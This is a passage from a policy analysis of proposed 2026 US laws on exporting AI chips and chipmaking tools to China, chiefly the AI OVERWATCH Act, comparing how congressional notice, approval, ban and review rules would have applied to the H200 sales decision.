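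Galeev and Sastry favor stronger multilateral institutions, while Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new formal body. Conditions in the chip industry partly support both views. Only a few governments would need to join. Besides the United States, CSIS names the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as holders of key technologies. But Taiwan has no formal diplomatic relations with any of the others, which would make a treaty difficult, so an informal committee like CoCom might work better.

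The bigger obstacle is probably the voting rule. A new committee that required unanimity, as CoCom did, would let the Dutch or Japanese government block American chip licenses. An allied veto would make it much slower for the United States to loosen its controls, but no recent administration has shown any sign of accepting one. If Washington kept its own licenses outside the committee, allies would have little reason to submit theirs. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would judge allied controls every year, without any allied review of American controls. The Senate bill still calls a negotiated agreement, with incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

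### Whether allied laws would slow an American reversal

If a future president let American companies sell advanced chipmaking tools to China again, Dutch and Japanese license requirements would stay in force, because the United States cannot repeal them. Whether they would restrict sales in practice depends on the machine.

The Dutch control on EUV machines would matter a great deal, because no American company makes them. Even if a president withdrew every American objection, exports to China would still need a Dutch license. For most other equipment, American and Japanese companies compete, and the American ones could sell as soon as BIS allowed it. Japan would then have to decide whether to maintain controls that no longer kept the machines from China and hurt only Japanese companies. CoCom's members faced the same choice in the 1970s, when American exceptions encouraged other members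 to ask for more.

The allies have also consistently been less strict than the United States. In 2023 they acted after Washington and adopted narrower controls, and in 2026 they resisted further ones. A government that joined partly because of American pressure is unlikely to keep its controls once the pressure stops. The Dutch insist on deciding for themselves, and that would apply equally to a decision to resume sales.

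The MATCH Act would do more than the allies' own laws to slow an American reversal. The House texts would require BIS to keep China-wide controls on American equipment for five years, and a president could not trade them away without a new act of Congress. However, a clause in Baumgartner's amendment could make a reversal easier. Under that clause, the law could not be read as requiring controls that an ally does not match in practice, so officials who wanted to drop an American restriction might cite Dutch or Japanese reluctance as their reason.

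## The chip export bills of 2026

Besides the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, several bills on the chips themselves would take back different amounts of BIS's power over sales to China. The most important in 2026 is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which followed two bills that did not become law in 2025.

### GAIN AI and SAFE Chips

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. Its September 2025 text would have required a company applying to ship an advanced chip to a country of concern to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal on it (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate passed the measure as part of its defense bill, but Khawam writes that it was dropped from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

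GAIN AI would have given American customers priority but set no limit on how fast an exported chip could be. It would have restrained exports while chips were scarce but done little once those customers had enough. Banks's office says the Trump administration later put the bill's core principles into the H200 rule, but BIS can drop them by publishing another rule.

The SAFE Chips Act would instead have made the Commerce Department refuse licenses, for 30 months, for any chip faster than those China could already buy. After that, Commerce could have loosened the rules if it briefed Congress a month in advance. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the bill on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. Congress did not act on it before BIS opened H200 sales in January.

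### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act. The acronym stands for a longer title about restricting exports of technology that high-risk buyers could turn into weapons. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. Banks introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30 with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) gives its full text.

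The bill divides data-center chips into two tiers. BIS must notify Congress before it approves a sale of "covered" chips to a country of concern, and it must refuse every license for "restricted" chips.

| | Covered: notice to Congress | Restricted: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) alone | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
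| Memory and connection speed, gigabytes per second | Memory 1,400, connections 1,100, or 1,700 together | No test |
| Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Those that meet only the memory and connection tests | Those that meet any of the TPP or density tests for covered chips |

The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19, falls in the covered tier, just under the density limit for restricted chips. Nvidia's top Blackwell chips exceed the limits. The refusal allows no exceptions or presidential waiver, even in an emergency.

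The last row is meant to stop Nvidia from repeating what it did with the H20. A new chip slower than the H200 would still be restricted if it met the lower processing tests, so a company could not avoid the restriction by designing one just under the 21,000 line. Khawam's conclusion that future chips "cannot be designed around the rules" goes slightly too far, because a new chip with exactly the H20's processing speed and size would miss all the processing tests. Its fast memory would make it a covered chip, so BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

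A chip is also covered if BIS lists it under entry 3A090. BIS could bring more chips under the notice requirement at any time by widening that list, but it could not release chips by narrowing it, because the numbers in the statute would still apply. The covered tier would therefore be quicker to tighten than to loosen, which was true only of the list of countries in the 1997 computer law.

The license requirement depends on who the buyer is as well as where the chips go. It applies to sales to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a country of concern, so selling to a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia would require a license. Selling to a Malaysian company that rented its chips to Tencent would not require one under this clause. BIS also could not replace individual licenses with a general license, the tool the Treasury has used to ease sanctions on Russia.

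### What BIS would have to tell Congress

At least 30 days before approving a sale of covered chips, BIS would send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The period is 60 days for anything it sends between July 10 and September 7. The committees would see the buyer, the quantity and the conditions, along with the analysis behind four certifications:

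- The license has verifiable and enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer has not supported, and will not support, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly.
- The sale will not harm the American defense industry, including the supply of chips and their memory to American customers.
- The sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
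- The sale will not harm national security.

These conditions are much stricter than the January rule's. An official would struggle to certify honestly that Tencent or Alibaba has never supported the Chinese military, since the Defense Department lists both as Chinese military companies. The third certification is nearly as hard to make unless officials may ignore small changes, because every chip sold to China narrows the American lead. The second certification preserves the aim of GAIN AI but moves the duty from the exporter to the government.

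The bill's weak point is enforcement. It would place these duties inside ECRA, which shields BIS from most lawsuits, so a court would probably not review a careless certification. Every time the president raised the computer speed limit, GAO found his report inadequate, and the increase took effect anyway.

The House and Senate versions differ on what Congress can do after it receives the notice. The Senate bill requires only the waiting period. Mast's June 2026 text, which he offered as an amendment to the House defense bill, also blocks the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The resolution may name only the type and quantity of chips and the buyer, which keeps prices and other commercial details out of a public document.

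That clause gives Congress little more power than it would have under the Senate version, because a joint resolution becomes law in the same way as any other bill. Congress must enact the resolution, including any veto override, within 30 days of receiving the notice. The limit stays at 30 days in summer, although BIS must then wait 60. Mast's text also has no fast-track procedure like the one for arms sales, so opponents could filibuster a resolution in the Senate.

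### Old licenses, frozen limits and trusted cloud companies

The bill would cancel every existing license for selling covered chips to buyers from countries of concern. BIS would then have to deny each new application within one business day, until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to assess, among other things, David Sacks's central argument for the sales, that China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips.

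The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and gives Congress no power to reject it. An administration that wanted to resume H200 sales could therefore write the strategy quickly. If an administration did nothing, the ban would stay in place.

BIS could not change the speed limits for either tier until 24 months after it sent the strategy. After that, a change would require a majority vote of the Operating Committee, 30 days' consultation with the two congressional committees, an updated strategy, and a finding by BIS that the change would not harm national security. The vote differs from ordinary licensing, in which the Operating Committee's chair normally decides alone. But all the Operating Committee's members answer to the president, and Congress would not have to consent.

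If the administration submitted the strategy in January 2027, the limits could not change before January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Khawam likewise argues that the January text would "run out the clock" on most of this administration. The next president would then have the power to change the limits.

One part of the bill would loosen controls by letting "trusted" American companies, such as large cloud providers, send covered chips to their own data centers abroad without a license. The exemption would not apply to China, Hong Kong, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS would have to set the standards for trusted status. A company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, check its customers and pass an annual audit, and investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of it.

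Supporters want these companies to build in allied countries before Chinese suppliers do. The exemption carries a risk because customers anywhere may rent the chips, even though the American company must keep ownership and control of them. Preventing Chinese use would depend on the customer checks and remote-access standards that BIS wrote.

### From a reaction to the H200 rule to a version of it

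In July 2026 Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill, with revisions that changed its purpose. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the revised text would write Trump's current chip controls, including those in the H200 rule, into law.

| | House committee text, January | S. 4456, April | Senate defense bill, as described in July and December |
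|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | Refusal with no end date | Refusal with no end date | Refusal for 18 months |
| H200-class chips | 30 days' notice, 60 in summer | 30 days' notice, 60 in summer | Certifications to Congress and a 30-day window |
| Blocking a sale | Joint resolution | No special provision | Congress could block a license in the 30-day window |
| Licenses already issued | Canceled | Canceled | No cancellation in Banks's summary |
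| Speed limits | Fixed for 24 months after the strategy | Fixed for 24 months after the strategy | No fixed period in Banks's summary |
| Trusted American companies | Exempt from some licenses | Exempt from some licenses | No exemption in Banks's summary |

The certifications changed too. According to Banks's office, Commerce would certify that a sale does not reduce American supply, divert global chip manufacturing capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or help unauthorized people access the chips remotely. His office's summary does not mention a certification that the buyer has never helped the Chinese military. If the final text leaves that out, Commerce could approve sales to Tencent much more easily than under S. 4456.

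The 18-month limit matters most for durability. If the defense bill became law in late December 2026 and the period began then, the ban would end around June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office, and the same administration would regain the power to license Blackwell chips. BIS's own rules would still restrict them, but BIS could replace those rules with new ones that take effect on the day they are published.

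An 18-month ban forces Congress to look again when the chips have changed, and it was probably easier for the White House and Republican leaders to accept. It would also protect against a sudden concession in trade talks during that time, which none of BIS's own rules can do, but it would not bind the president's successor.

### Tracking chips and renting them abroad

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling, which a license requirement cannot stop by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for the bill, says in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that exported chips would need a way to verify their location. Faisal reports that the version for the defense bill would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

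A server at a known location can check where a chip is by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip of 20 milliseconds means the chip can be no more than 2,000 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the area further. Slow networks make a chip look more distant than it is, but it cannot look closer as long as its signing key stays secret.

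An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defense bill in June starts more cautiously. Commerce would first study which mechanisms work reliably, consulting other departments and the public, and report to Congress. Studying first makes sense for an unproven requirement, but it gives officials who dislike the idea a chance to conclude that no mechanism is ready.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that "neoclouds" outside the United States, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. The bill would still be useful because Nvidia could drop this policy as easily as it adopted it. China is unlikely to welcome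 tracked chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that use American chips without importing them. ECRA lets BIS control the export of a chip, but renting time on one over the internet moves no goods across a border. In November BIS worked around this by requiring licenses for chips bound for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The act, which the House passed by a wide margin in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access directly. It would not require BIS to do so, so it would close a legal gap without making the policy harder to reverse. The defense bill's version of AI OVERWATCH reportedly includes its own remote access language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

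### The Nvidia controversy

In early November 2026, news reports described a relationship between Huang and Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and said she was suspected of being a Chinese intelligence agent. Nvidia opened an inquiry, and its chief executive resigned and then returned. Her alleged work for Chinese intelligence remains unproven, and Beijing has denied it.

Lawmakers and advocates said the Nvidia spy allegations made Congress more likely to pass chip legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). But three chip measures were already candidates for the annual defense bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). A July 15 press item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech* (2026), had reported that the Senate's package of agreed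 changes to the defense bill would include AI OVERWATCH, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. The scandal therefore explains why leaders moved in November and December, but the bills already had support.

It may also have weakened the opposition. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting GAIN AI, "and now you're saying you're for it".

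### Where the defense bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee followed on June 12 by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. The full House passed its version on July 22. On December 3, Tim Scott agreed to attach the three chip bills to the defense bill. According to Faisal, his was the last approval the chip bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

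As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text of the defense authorization act, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so sponsors want their bills in it. But GAIN AI dropped out at this stage in 2025, and Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that the chip provisions could slip to 2027. Disputes over provisions unrelated to chips could also slow the bill. The House version included the SAVE America Act, a Republican voting measure, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

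Trump's own position is less clear than his administration's was in January, when Sacks, then his AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called AI OVERWATCH an attack on presidential authority. Since then BIS has tightened its rules for foreign data centers, and Banks has presented the bill as support for Trump's policy. Faisal's account of the December agreement mentions no veto threat.

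Trump would find it hard to veto the chip provisions because he would have to reject the entire defense bill. He vetoed a defense bill once, in December 2020, over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him nine days later, the only override of his first term. Sustaining a veto takes 34 senators, and they would find it much easier to vote against a separate chip bill than against military pay.

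### The objections and the replies

Opponents say the bill intrudes on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam replies that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports only because Congress delegated that power. Congress has required notice of arms sales for 50 years, bans arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism unless the president waives the ban, and took satellite licensing away from Commerce in 1998. No court has struck down the arms-sale procedure in its present form.

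The best precedent for the constitutional objection to the bills is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a passport law because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign governments. The objection is still legally weak, because the Court tied that ruling to recognition and the Constitution expressly gives Congress power over foreign commerce. A clause that let a single committee block a license by placing a hold on it would be vulnerable under *INS v. Chadha*, but none of the main versions has one.

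Some of the public campaign against the bill misdescribed it. In the days before the January vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks, two of which contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several said the bill would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" sales to China. The bill gives Congress a chance to stop a sale, but gives none of its members the power to approve one. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not identify who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

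A more practical complaint is that the bill would delay sales. BIS would have to send Congress the proposed license, so the 30 days would start only after the departments had finished a review that can already take 90 days or more. Another month of uncertainty could matter to a Chinese cloud company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, but Beijing's own import approvals held up H200 deliveries for longer than that in 2026. Sales to allies would not face the wait, and trusted American companies would not need some licenses.

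The commercial cost of the ban is larger. Khawam estimates that mandatory refusal would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new chips appear. AI developers have an interest in the ban, since they compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Supporters rely on estimates of how much computing power the chips would add in China. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites Chris McGuire's calculation that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Exporters applied to send more than three million chips, but Nvidia delivered far fewer, so the estimate is better evidence of what the policy permits than of what it has caused.

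Critics also worry that the United States will look like an unreliable supplier. Their strongest evidence is the clause canceling existing licenses, because buyers with valid approvals would lose them overnight. In July Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But BIS can already revoke any license without notice, and it stopped and restored H20 sales within 96 days. Chinese buyers therefore had reason to doubt American supply before Congress did anything, and with a limit in law they would at least know which chips they could not expect to buy.

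The last major objection is that fixed numbers go out of date, as the 2,000 MTOPS limit did. The AI OVERWATCH Act handles this better than the 1997 law. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so it should not cover office computers. It also eventually lets BIS adjust the numbers. But buyers can put excluded gaming chips in data centers, and BIS's existing rules would still have to cover those sales.

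An outdated limit also does less harm when it applies only to adversaries. If a 21,000 TPP chip becomes ordinary by 2030, American companies would lose Chinese sales but could still sell it everywhere else. The more serious risk is that China learns to make equivalent chips, because the ban would then cost American companies revenue without denying China anything. No version of AI OVERWATCH has a test that would lift the ban automatically if that happened, although the MATCH Act has one for most machines.

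### Khawam's case for a process

Khawam would apply the notice procedure to the most powerful chips too, instead of banning them. He argues that a ban reflects one assessment of the threat at one political moment, and that legislative inertia can keep it in place after the reasons for it are gone. He thinks the arms-sale law has lasted since 1976 partly because it "encodes a process rather than a policy outcome".

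His version would have informal holds but no emergency waiver. Officials could drop a sale quietly after learning that Congress objected, and a president would not face a ban that looked like a vote of no confidence. He concedes that this works only if the executive accepts congressional oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably could not assume that.

The history of arms sales supports his claim about the law but not his claim about the sales. The notice procedure has lasted through nine presidents, but Congress has not blocked a single sale in that time, so a procedure can last for decades without keeping any particular restriction in place. The satellite law wrote the restriction itself into statute, and it kept satellites on the munitions list for 14 years, through three presidencies, even though the government came to think the listing was a mistake. This supports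 his warning about inertia, but it also shows that a restriction written into law can last.

The choice between a ban and a review process therefore depends on whether Congress worries more about an administration that wants to sell or a ban that no longer makes sense. For chips on the level of Blackwell, the first danger is more immediate, because China cannot yet make comparable chips and a sale cannot be undone. S. 4456 bans the top tier, requires review of the rest, and lets officials move the line between them after two years.

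## How the H200 decision would have gone under other rules

The chip bills combine several kinds of rule, so it is hard to tell from their texts what each rule would do alone. The H200 decision is a good test case because its timetable is public. President Trump announced the sales on December 8, 2025, and the BIS rule that allowed them took effect on January 15, 2026.

The comparison assumes that each law was already in force, that Trump wanted the sales, that officials finished their paperwork on the day of the announcement, and that every member of Congress voted. The dates leave out the time needed for laboratory testing and Beijing's import approvals, which held up most actual deliveries until August.

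### Seven rules applied to one decision

| Rule in force | Who must act before chips ship | What would stop the sale | Earliest legal shipment | How the president could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | BIS | A new law, with two-thirds of both chambers after a veto | December 8, 2025 | No need |
| Report to Congress and a 30-day wait | BIS | The same | January 7, 2026 | File a thin report |
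| Notice, with a joint resolution of disapproval | BIS | Two-thirds of both chambers within 30 days | January 7, 2026 | Hold the veto until late in the 30 days |
| Joint resolution of approval | BIS, both chambers and the president | A majority of either chamber, or no vote | The day he signs the resolution | Attach the approval to a bill that must pass |
| Speed limit in statute, with a 180-day wait to raise it | The president, by reporting to Congress, then BIS | A new law, with two-thirds of both chambers after a veto | June 6, 2026 | Start the wait before announcing the sale |
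| Mandatory refusal | Both chambers and the president, by a new law | A majority of either chamber, 41 senators, or no vote | The day the new law takes effect | Decline to enforce the ban |
| Independent commission with a presidential override | A majority of commissioners, or the president if they refuse | Two-thirds of both chambers against his order | December 8, 2025 if the commission agrees; about three months later if it refuses | Replace the commissioners |

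Under present law BIS could have licensed H200s on the day of the announcement, even with its presumption of denial still in place. Congress probably did have one quick way to object to the rule that followed, the Congressional Review Act (chapter 8 of title 5 of the U.S. Code), because ECRA exempts BIS from other parts of title 5 but does not name that chapter. The Act lets 30 senators petition to take a resolution against a new agency rule out of committee, and opponents cannot filibuster the resolution. Senators used such a petition in 2026 against an Education Department rule on student loans. The president can veto the resolution, however, and striking down the H200 rule would only have restored the presumption of denial, under which BIS could still have approved licenses one at a time.

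A required report with a 30-day wait would have hardly constrained the administration, because the wait would have ended on January 7, eight days before the actual rule took effect. Six senators proposed this arrangement for H200-class chips in S. 4456, but their bill would have taken somewhat longer because it also includes a temporary ban. Even if officials had sent Congress the required AI strategy on December 8, the ban would have lasted 14 more days, and the 30-day wait would then have made January 21 the earliest shipping date.

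The bill's certifications might have mattered more than the wait. One would have required officials to certify that the government "has no information indicating" that the buyer has supported the Chinese military. Officials who took that wording seriously would have had to rule out Tencent and Alibaba.

Under the speed-limit rule, Congress would bar licenses for chips above a set speed but let the president raise that limit after a report and a waiting period, much as the 1997 law did with its notice level for computers. BIS's known approvals all came between December 2025 and May 2026, so a 180-day wait would have blocked all the H200 approvals among them. It would probably have delayed few chips, since hardly any had shipped by mid-July. A 60-day wait would have ended on February 6.

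The commission's timetable comes from the 1978 nuclear law, under which a president's override takes effect only after 60 days of congressional session, not counting long recesses. Congress would have had most of the winter to object. However, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals has since made it much easier for a president to replace the commissioners instead of overriding them.

Mandatory refusal would have been stricter for the H200 than any version of AI OVERWATCH, all of which would have let BIS license that chip. The SAFE Chips Act came closest to mandatory refusal, with a 30-month ban. Under a permanent ban, Trump would have needed Congress to change the law before he could allow H200 sales. Congress would probably have done that through the next annual defense act, about a year away.

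### When Congress does nothing

Approval and disapproval rules differ mainly in what happens if Congress does not vote. The sale goes ahead under a disapproval rule but not under an approval rule. Even specialists can confuse the two. CRS described H.R. 6875, Mast's original version of AI OVERWATCH, as barring licenses unless Congress approved them by joint resolution. But the text Mast introduced on December 18, 2025 blocks a license only if Congress enacts a resolution against it, and no version of the bill requires approval. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* also describes the resolution as one of disapproval.

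The choice matters a great deal when the president's own party controls Congress. In January 2026, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* quoted a source who had not heard "any support for the current policy" among House Republicans, but most Republicans avoided criticizing the sales in public. Under a disapproval rule, members who disliked the sales would have had to vote against their president twice, first to pass the resolution and then to override his veto. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least 20 of them would have had to join every Democrat to reach the 67 votes needed for an override. Under an approval rule, Republicans could have blocked the sales by leaving the resolution off the calendar.

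Mast's June 2026 text gives Congress only 30 days for disapproval, including any override. If a committee took ten days, as the arms-sale law allows in the Senate, and the president used the ten days, not counting Sundays, that the Constitution gives him to sign or veto, Congress would have eight or nine days for four votes, two in each chamber. Some of those days would have fallen in the Christmas recess. The bill does not extend the deadline for the recess and, unlike the 2017 Russia sanctions law, does not add days for an override.

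The drawback of an approval rule is that a sale could fail because the Senate was busy or because one leader wanted something unrelated from the White House, and nobody would have to explain why. Supporters of the rule can answer that a president who really wants approval can get it. Congress approved the nuclear agreement with India, which was far more complicated than a chip license, and Bush signed the approval four weeks after submitting the agreement. At that speed, Trump could have had his approval in early January 2026. But the agreement's supporters had spent three years preparing for that vote.

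### How Senate debate rules change the count

Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, but laws that limit debate, such as the one on arms sales, let a simple majority pass a resolution. The table shows how many supporters a president needs to carry out a sale.

| Rule | Senators the president needs | Representatives the president needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, with or without a debate limit | 34, to sustain a veto | or 146, to sustain a veto |
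| Approval, with a debate limit | 50 and the vice president | and 218 |
| Approval, without one | 60 | and 218 |

Under disapproval, the president needs enough supporters in only one chamber. Limiting debate does not change that number, but it makes the fight more visible. Without a limit, 41 senators can block a resolution, so the president never has to veto it. The Rusal sanctions relief survived this way in 2019, although 57 senators opposed it.

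If the law required Congress to approve a sale, the president would need both chambers, and the Senate's 60-vote rule would work against him. A debate limit would reduce the number of senators he needs by ten, making approval noticeably easier to win. If the law also let any member call up the resolution after a deadline, it would force a vote. Members could then no longer stop a sale by ignoring it, and voters would know who had stopped it.

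Mast's June 2026 text, by contrast, drops the procedures in his December 2025 bill for speeding up disapproval resolutions. The December bill gave these resolutions the arms-sale law's fast track in the Senate. In the House, it gave a resolution priority only after a committee had reported it, so a committee could still block one by doing nothing. Without the Senate fast track, senators could use up much of the 30 days arguing over whether to take up a resolution.

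### A chip that has become ordinary

A rule that would have stopped the H200 sales looks worse when loosening makes sense. By 2030, for example, Chinese factories could be making large numbers of chips equal to the H200 at lower prices, and BIS might want to let American companies compete. In a separate case, a company could design a new chip just under the limit, and BIS might want to block its sale before Chinese buyers stocked up.

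| Rule in force | Freeing an ordinary chip | Stopping a chip just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Same day | Same day |
| Report and a 30-day wait | 30 days for each license | Same day |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | 30 days for each license | Same day |
| Joint resolution of approval | When both chambers vote | Same day |
| Speed limit with a 180-day wait | 180 days | Same day, if the wait applies only to increases |
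| Mandatory refusal | When Congress changes the law | Same day for a license requirement; a new law to extend the ban |
| Independent commission | When a majority agrees | When a majority agrees |

The approval and mandatory refusal rules protect most strongly against a bad reversal, but they also make a good one hardest. Under both, the outcome depends on how many people consent, not on whether the chip still matters. An ordinary chip might attract less opposition than the H200 did, but also less interest, so its exporters would have to persuade leaders in both chambers to spend time on it. Satellite makers had the same difficulty under the 1998 law.

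Disapproval handles this case well, because a sale that nobody objects to goes ahead after 30 days. If BIS had to send Congress a full set of certifications for every sale of a common chip, though, committee staff would soon stop reading them, including the few that deserved attention. A commission would do better than Congress only if its criteria concerned the chip rather than the buyer, since Tencent's ties to the military would be the same whether the chip was rare or ordinary.

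A problem with AI OVERWATCH is that its control would tighten without anyone deciding that it should. It sets a much lower limit for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 than for older ones like the H200, and chip companies stop making old models after a few years. Once Nvidia retired the H200, it could not offer China any new data-center chip even a third as fast.

### Tightening in a hurry

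Most of the designs still allow fast tightening because they apply only to approvals. BIS stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025, and it could still send such a letter under a rule requiring Congress to approve sales. A waiting period that applies to both loosening and tightening would delay new restrictions. Mast's June text lets BIS "add or modify" its speed limits only after the two-year freeze, so officials could not lower them during that time either.

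The damage would be limited because BIS could still require a license for the new chip under its ordinary powers and refuse every application. If it listed the chip under entry 3A090, the requirement to notify Congress would also apply. But BIS could not move the chip into the tier for which later officials must refuse licenses, so a new administration could license it after 30 days. Congress could fix this by freezing only increases in the limits and letting BIS lower them at any time.

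An independent commission would be the slowest to stop sales, because commissioners would have to meet and vote. News of the meeting could send buyers rushing to place orders. The law could let the chair impose a temporary stop that would lapse after, say, 60 days unless a majority confirmed it.

None of these rules helps if officials do not want to tighten controls. If the administration wanted to allow exports of the new chip, opponents would need a new law to block them. That makes the ban on new chips above 4,800 TPP useful despite its faults, since it catches many redesigned chips automatically.

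### Clauses that Congress could combine

#### Automatic review dates

To keep a limit from going stale, a clause could require BIS to propose a new one, or defend the old one, every two years. The old limit would stay in force during the review. Congress would have to vote on the proposal within a fixed time under limited debate, and if it didn't vote, the old limit would remain. This would be better than an expiry date, which hands the decision back to BIS. Exporters would get a regular chance to argue that a chip had become ordinary, and a president could not end the control by waiting.

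AI OVERWATCH relies on a freeze instead, lasting 18 months in the December 2025 bill and 24 months in the June text. Neither text guarantees a vote in Congress afterward.

#### Thresholds that move

Congress could also replace a fixed number with a formula. The simplest ties the limit to the fastest chip American companies sell:

limit = r × TPP of the fastest American chip on sale

Suppose the fastest chip has a TPP of 40,000 and Congress sets r at 0.4. The limit is then 16,000, just enough to allow the H200. When the fastest chip reaches 80,000, the limit rises to 32,000 without anyone having to approve it, and China can buy chips that S. 4456 would now ban. The formula keeps the chips China can buy a fixed proportion behind the fastest one, but it doesn't limit how many China buys, so a buyer can get the same total computing power by buying two and a half times as many slower chips.

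Tying the limit to the best chip that Chinese factories make in volume fits the purpose of the control better, because the limit would rise only as the restriction stopped denying China anything. AI OVERWATCH already requires an assessment of Chinese chip production for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, so officials would have a starting figure. But officials who wanted to allow sales could exaggerate what China makes, as the administration did with the number of server makers in 2002. GAO should check the figure before a new limit takes effect.

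Even an accurate figure would not be enough if Chinese factories could make the chip but could not meet demand, because imports would still add to China's computing power. The formula should therefore require both comparable speed and enough supply to meet Chinese demand. With those two tests, Congress could require its own approval for chips above the limit and let BIS license the rest after notice.

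#### A right to sue

Written conditions mean little if nobody can enforce them, and the companies that sell the chips have little reason to try.

American chip buyers would be more promising plaintiffs. The December 2025 bill required BIS, before approving a sale to China, to certify that there were enough chips and components to meet all American demand. An American company with an unfilled order could show a concrete injury if the certification was false, and a judge could check the certification against order books. Under the later texts, the test is only whether a sale would harm the defense industry, including the supply of chips to Americans. That test is vaguer, and a finding under it would be harder to disprove.

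Congress would have to lift ECRA's bar on lawsuits to allow this, and it should do so narrowly, because a general right to sue would help Nvidia delay new restrictions at least as much as it would help critics delay sales. The clause could cover only licenses for exports to countries of concern, and let judges review whether BIS had sent the notice, waited the required time and had evidence for each certification. Judges would still hesitate to second-guess secret intelligence about a buyer. Congress could also settle the dispute over the 25 percent tariff, either by amending the fee ban or, as CRS suggests, by legislating on how much officials may consider government revenue in export decisions.

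#### Staff and money for BIS

Certifications, reviews and quick tightening of controls all depend on people who understand chips. In January 2026 Representatives Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, planned to introduce the BIS STRENGTH Act, which would let Commerce appoint 25 technical experts. Kamlager-Dove said the loss of career experts over the previous year had "significantly undermined" the bureau's work. Axios reported that a spending package then before Congress would give BIS $235 million.

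The staffing clause may be the easiest to pass, because members can vote for it without opposing the president. Shreve had not spoken out against the H200 decision, and a spokesperson presented the bill as a way to help the administration make informed choices. But the bill would keep salaries within existing federal pay limits, which makes it hard to compete with chip companies for engineers.

Hiring more staff would not stop a president from ignoring their advice, and more money would not fill posts that officials choose to leave empty. Congress could deal with the second problem by barring BIS from approving licenses for advanced chips to a country of concern unless it had a minimum number of technical reviewers and inspectors in place. An administration that wanted to sell chips would then have its own reason to hire them. ECRA's fee ban keeps BIS from charging exporters for the reviewers,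 so Congress would have to pay for them, preferably for several years at a time.
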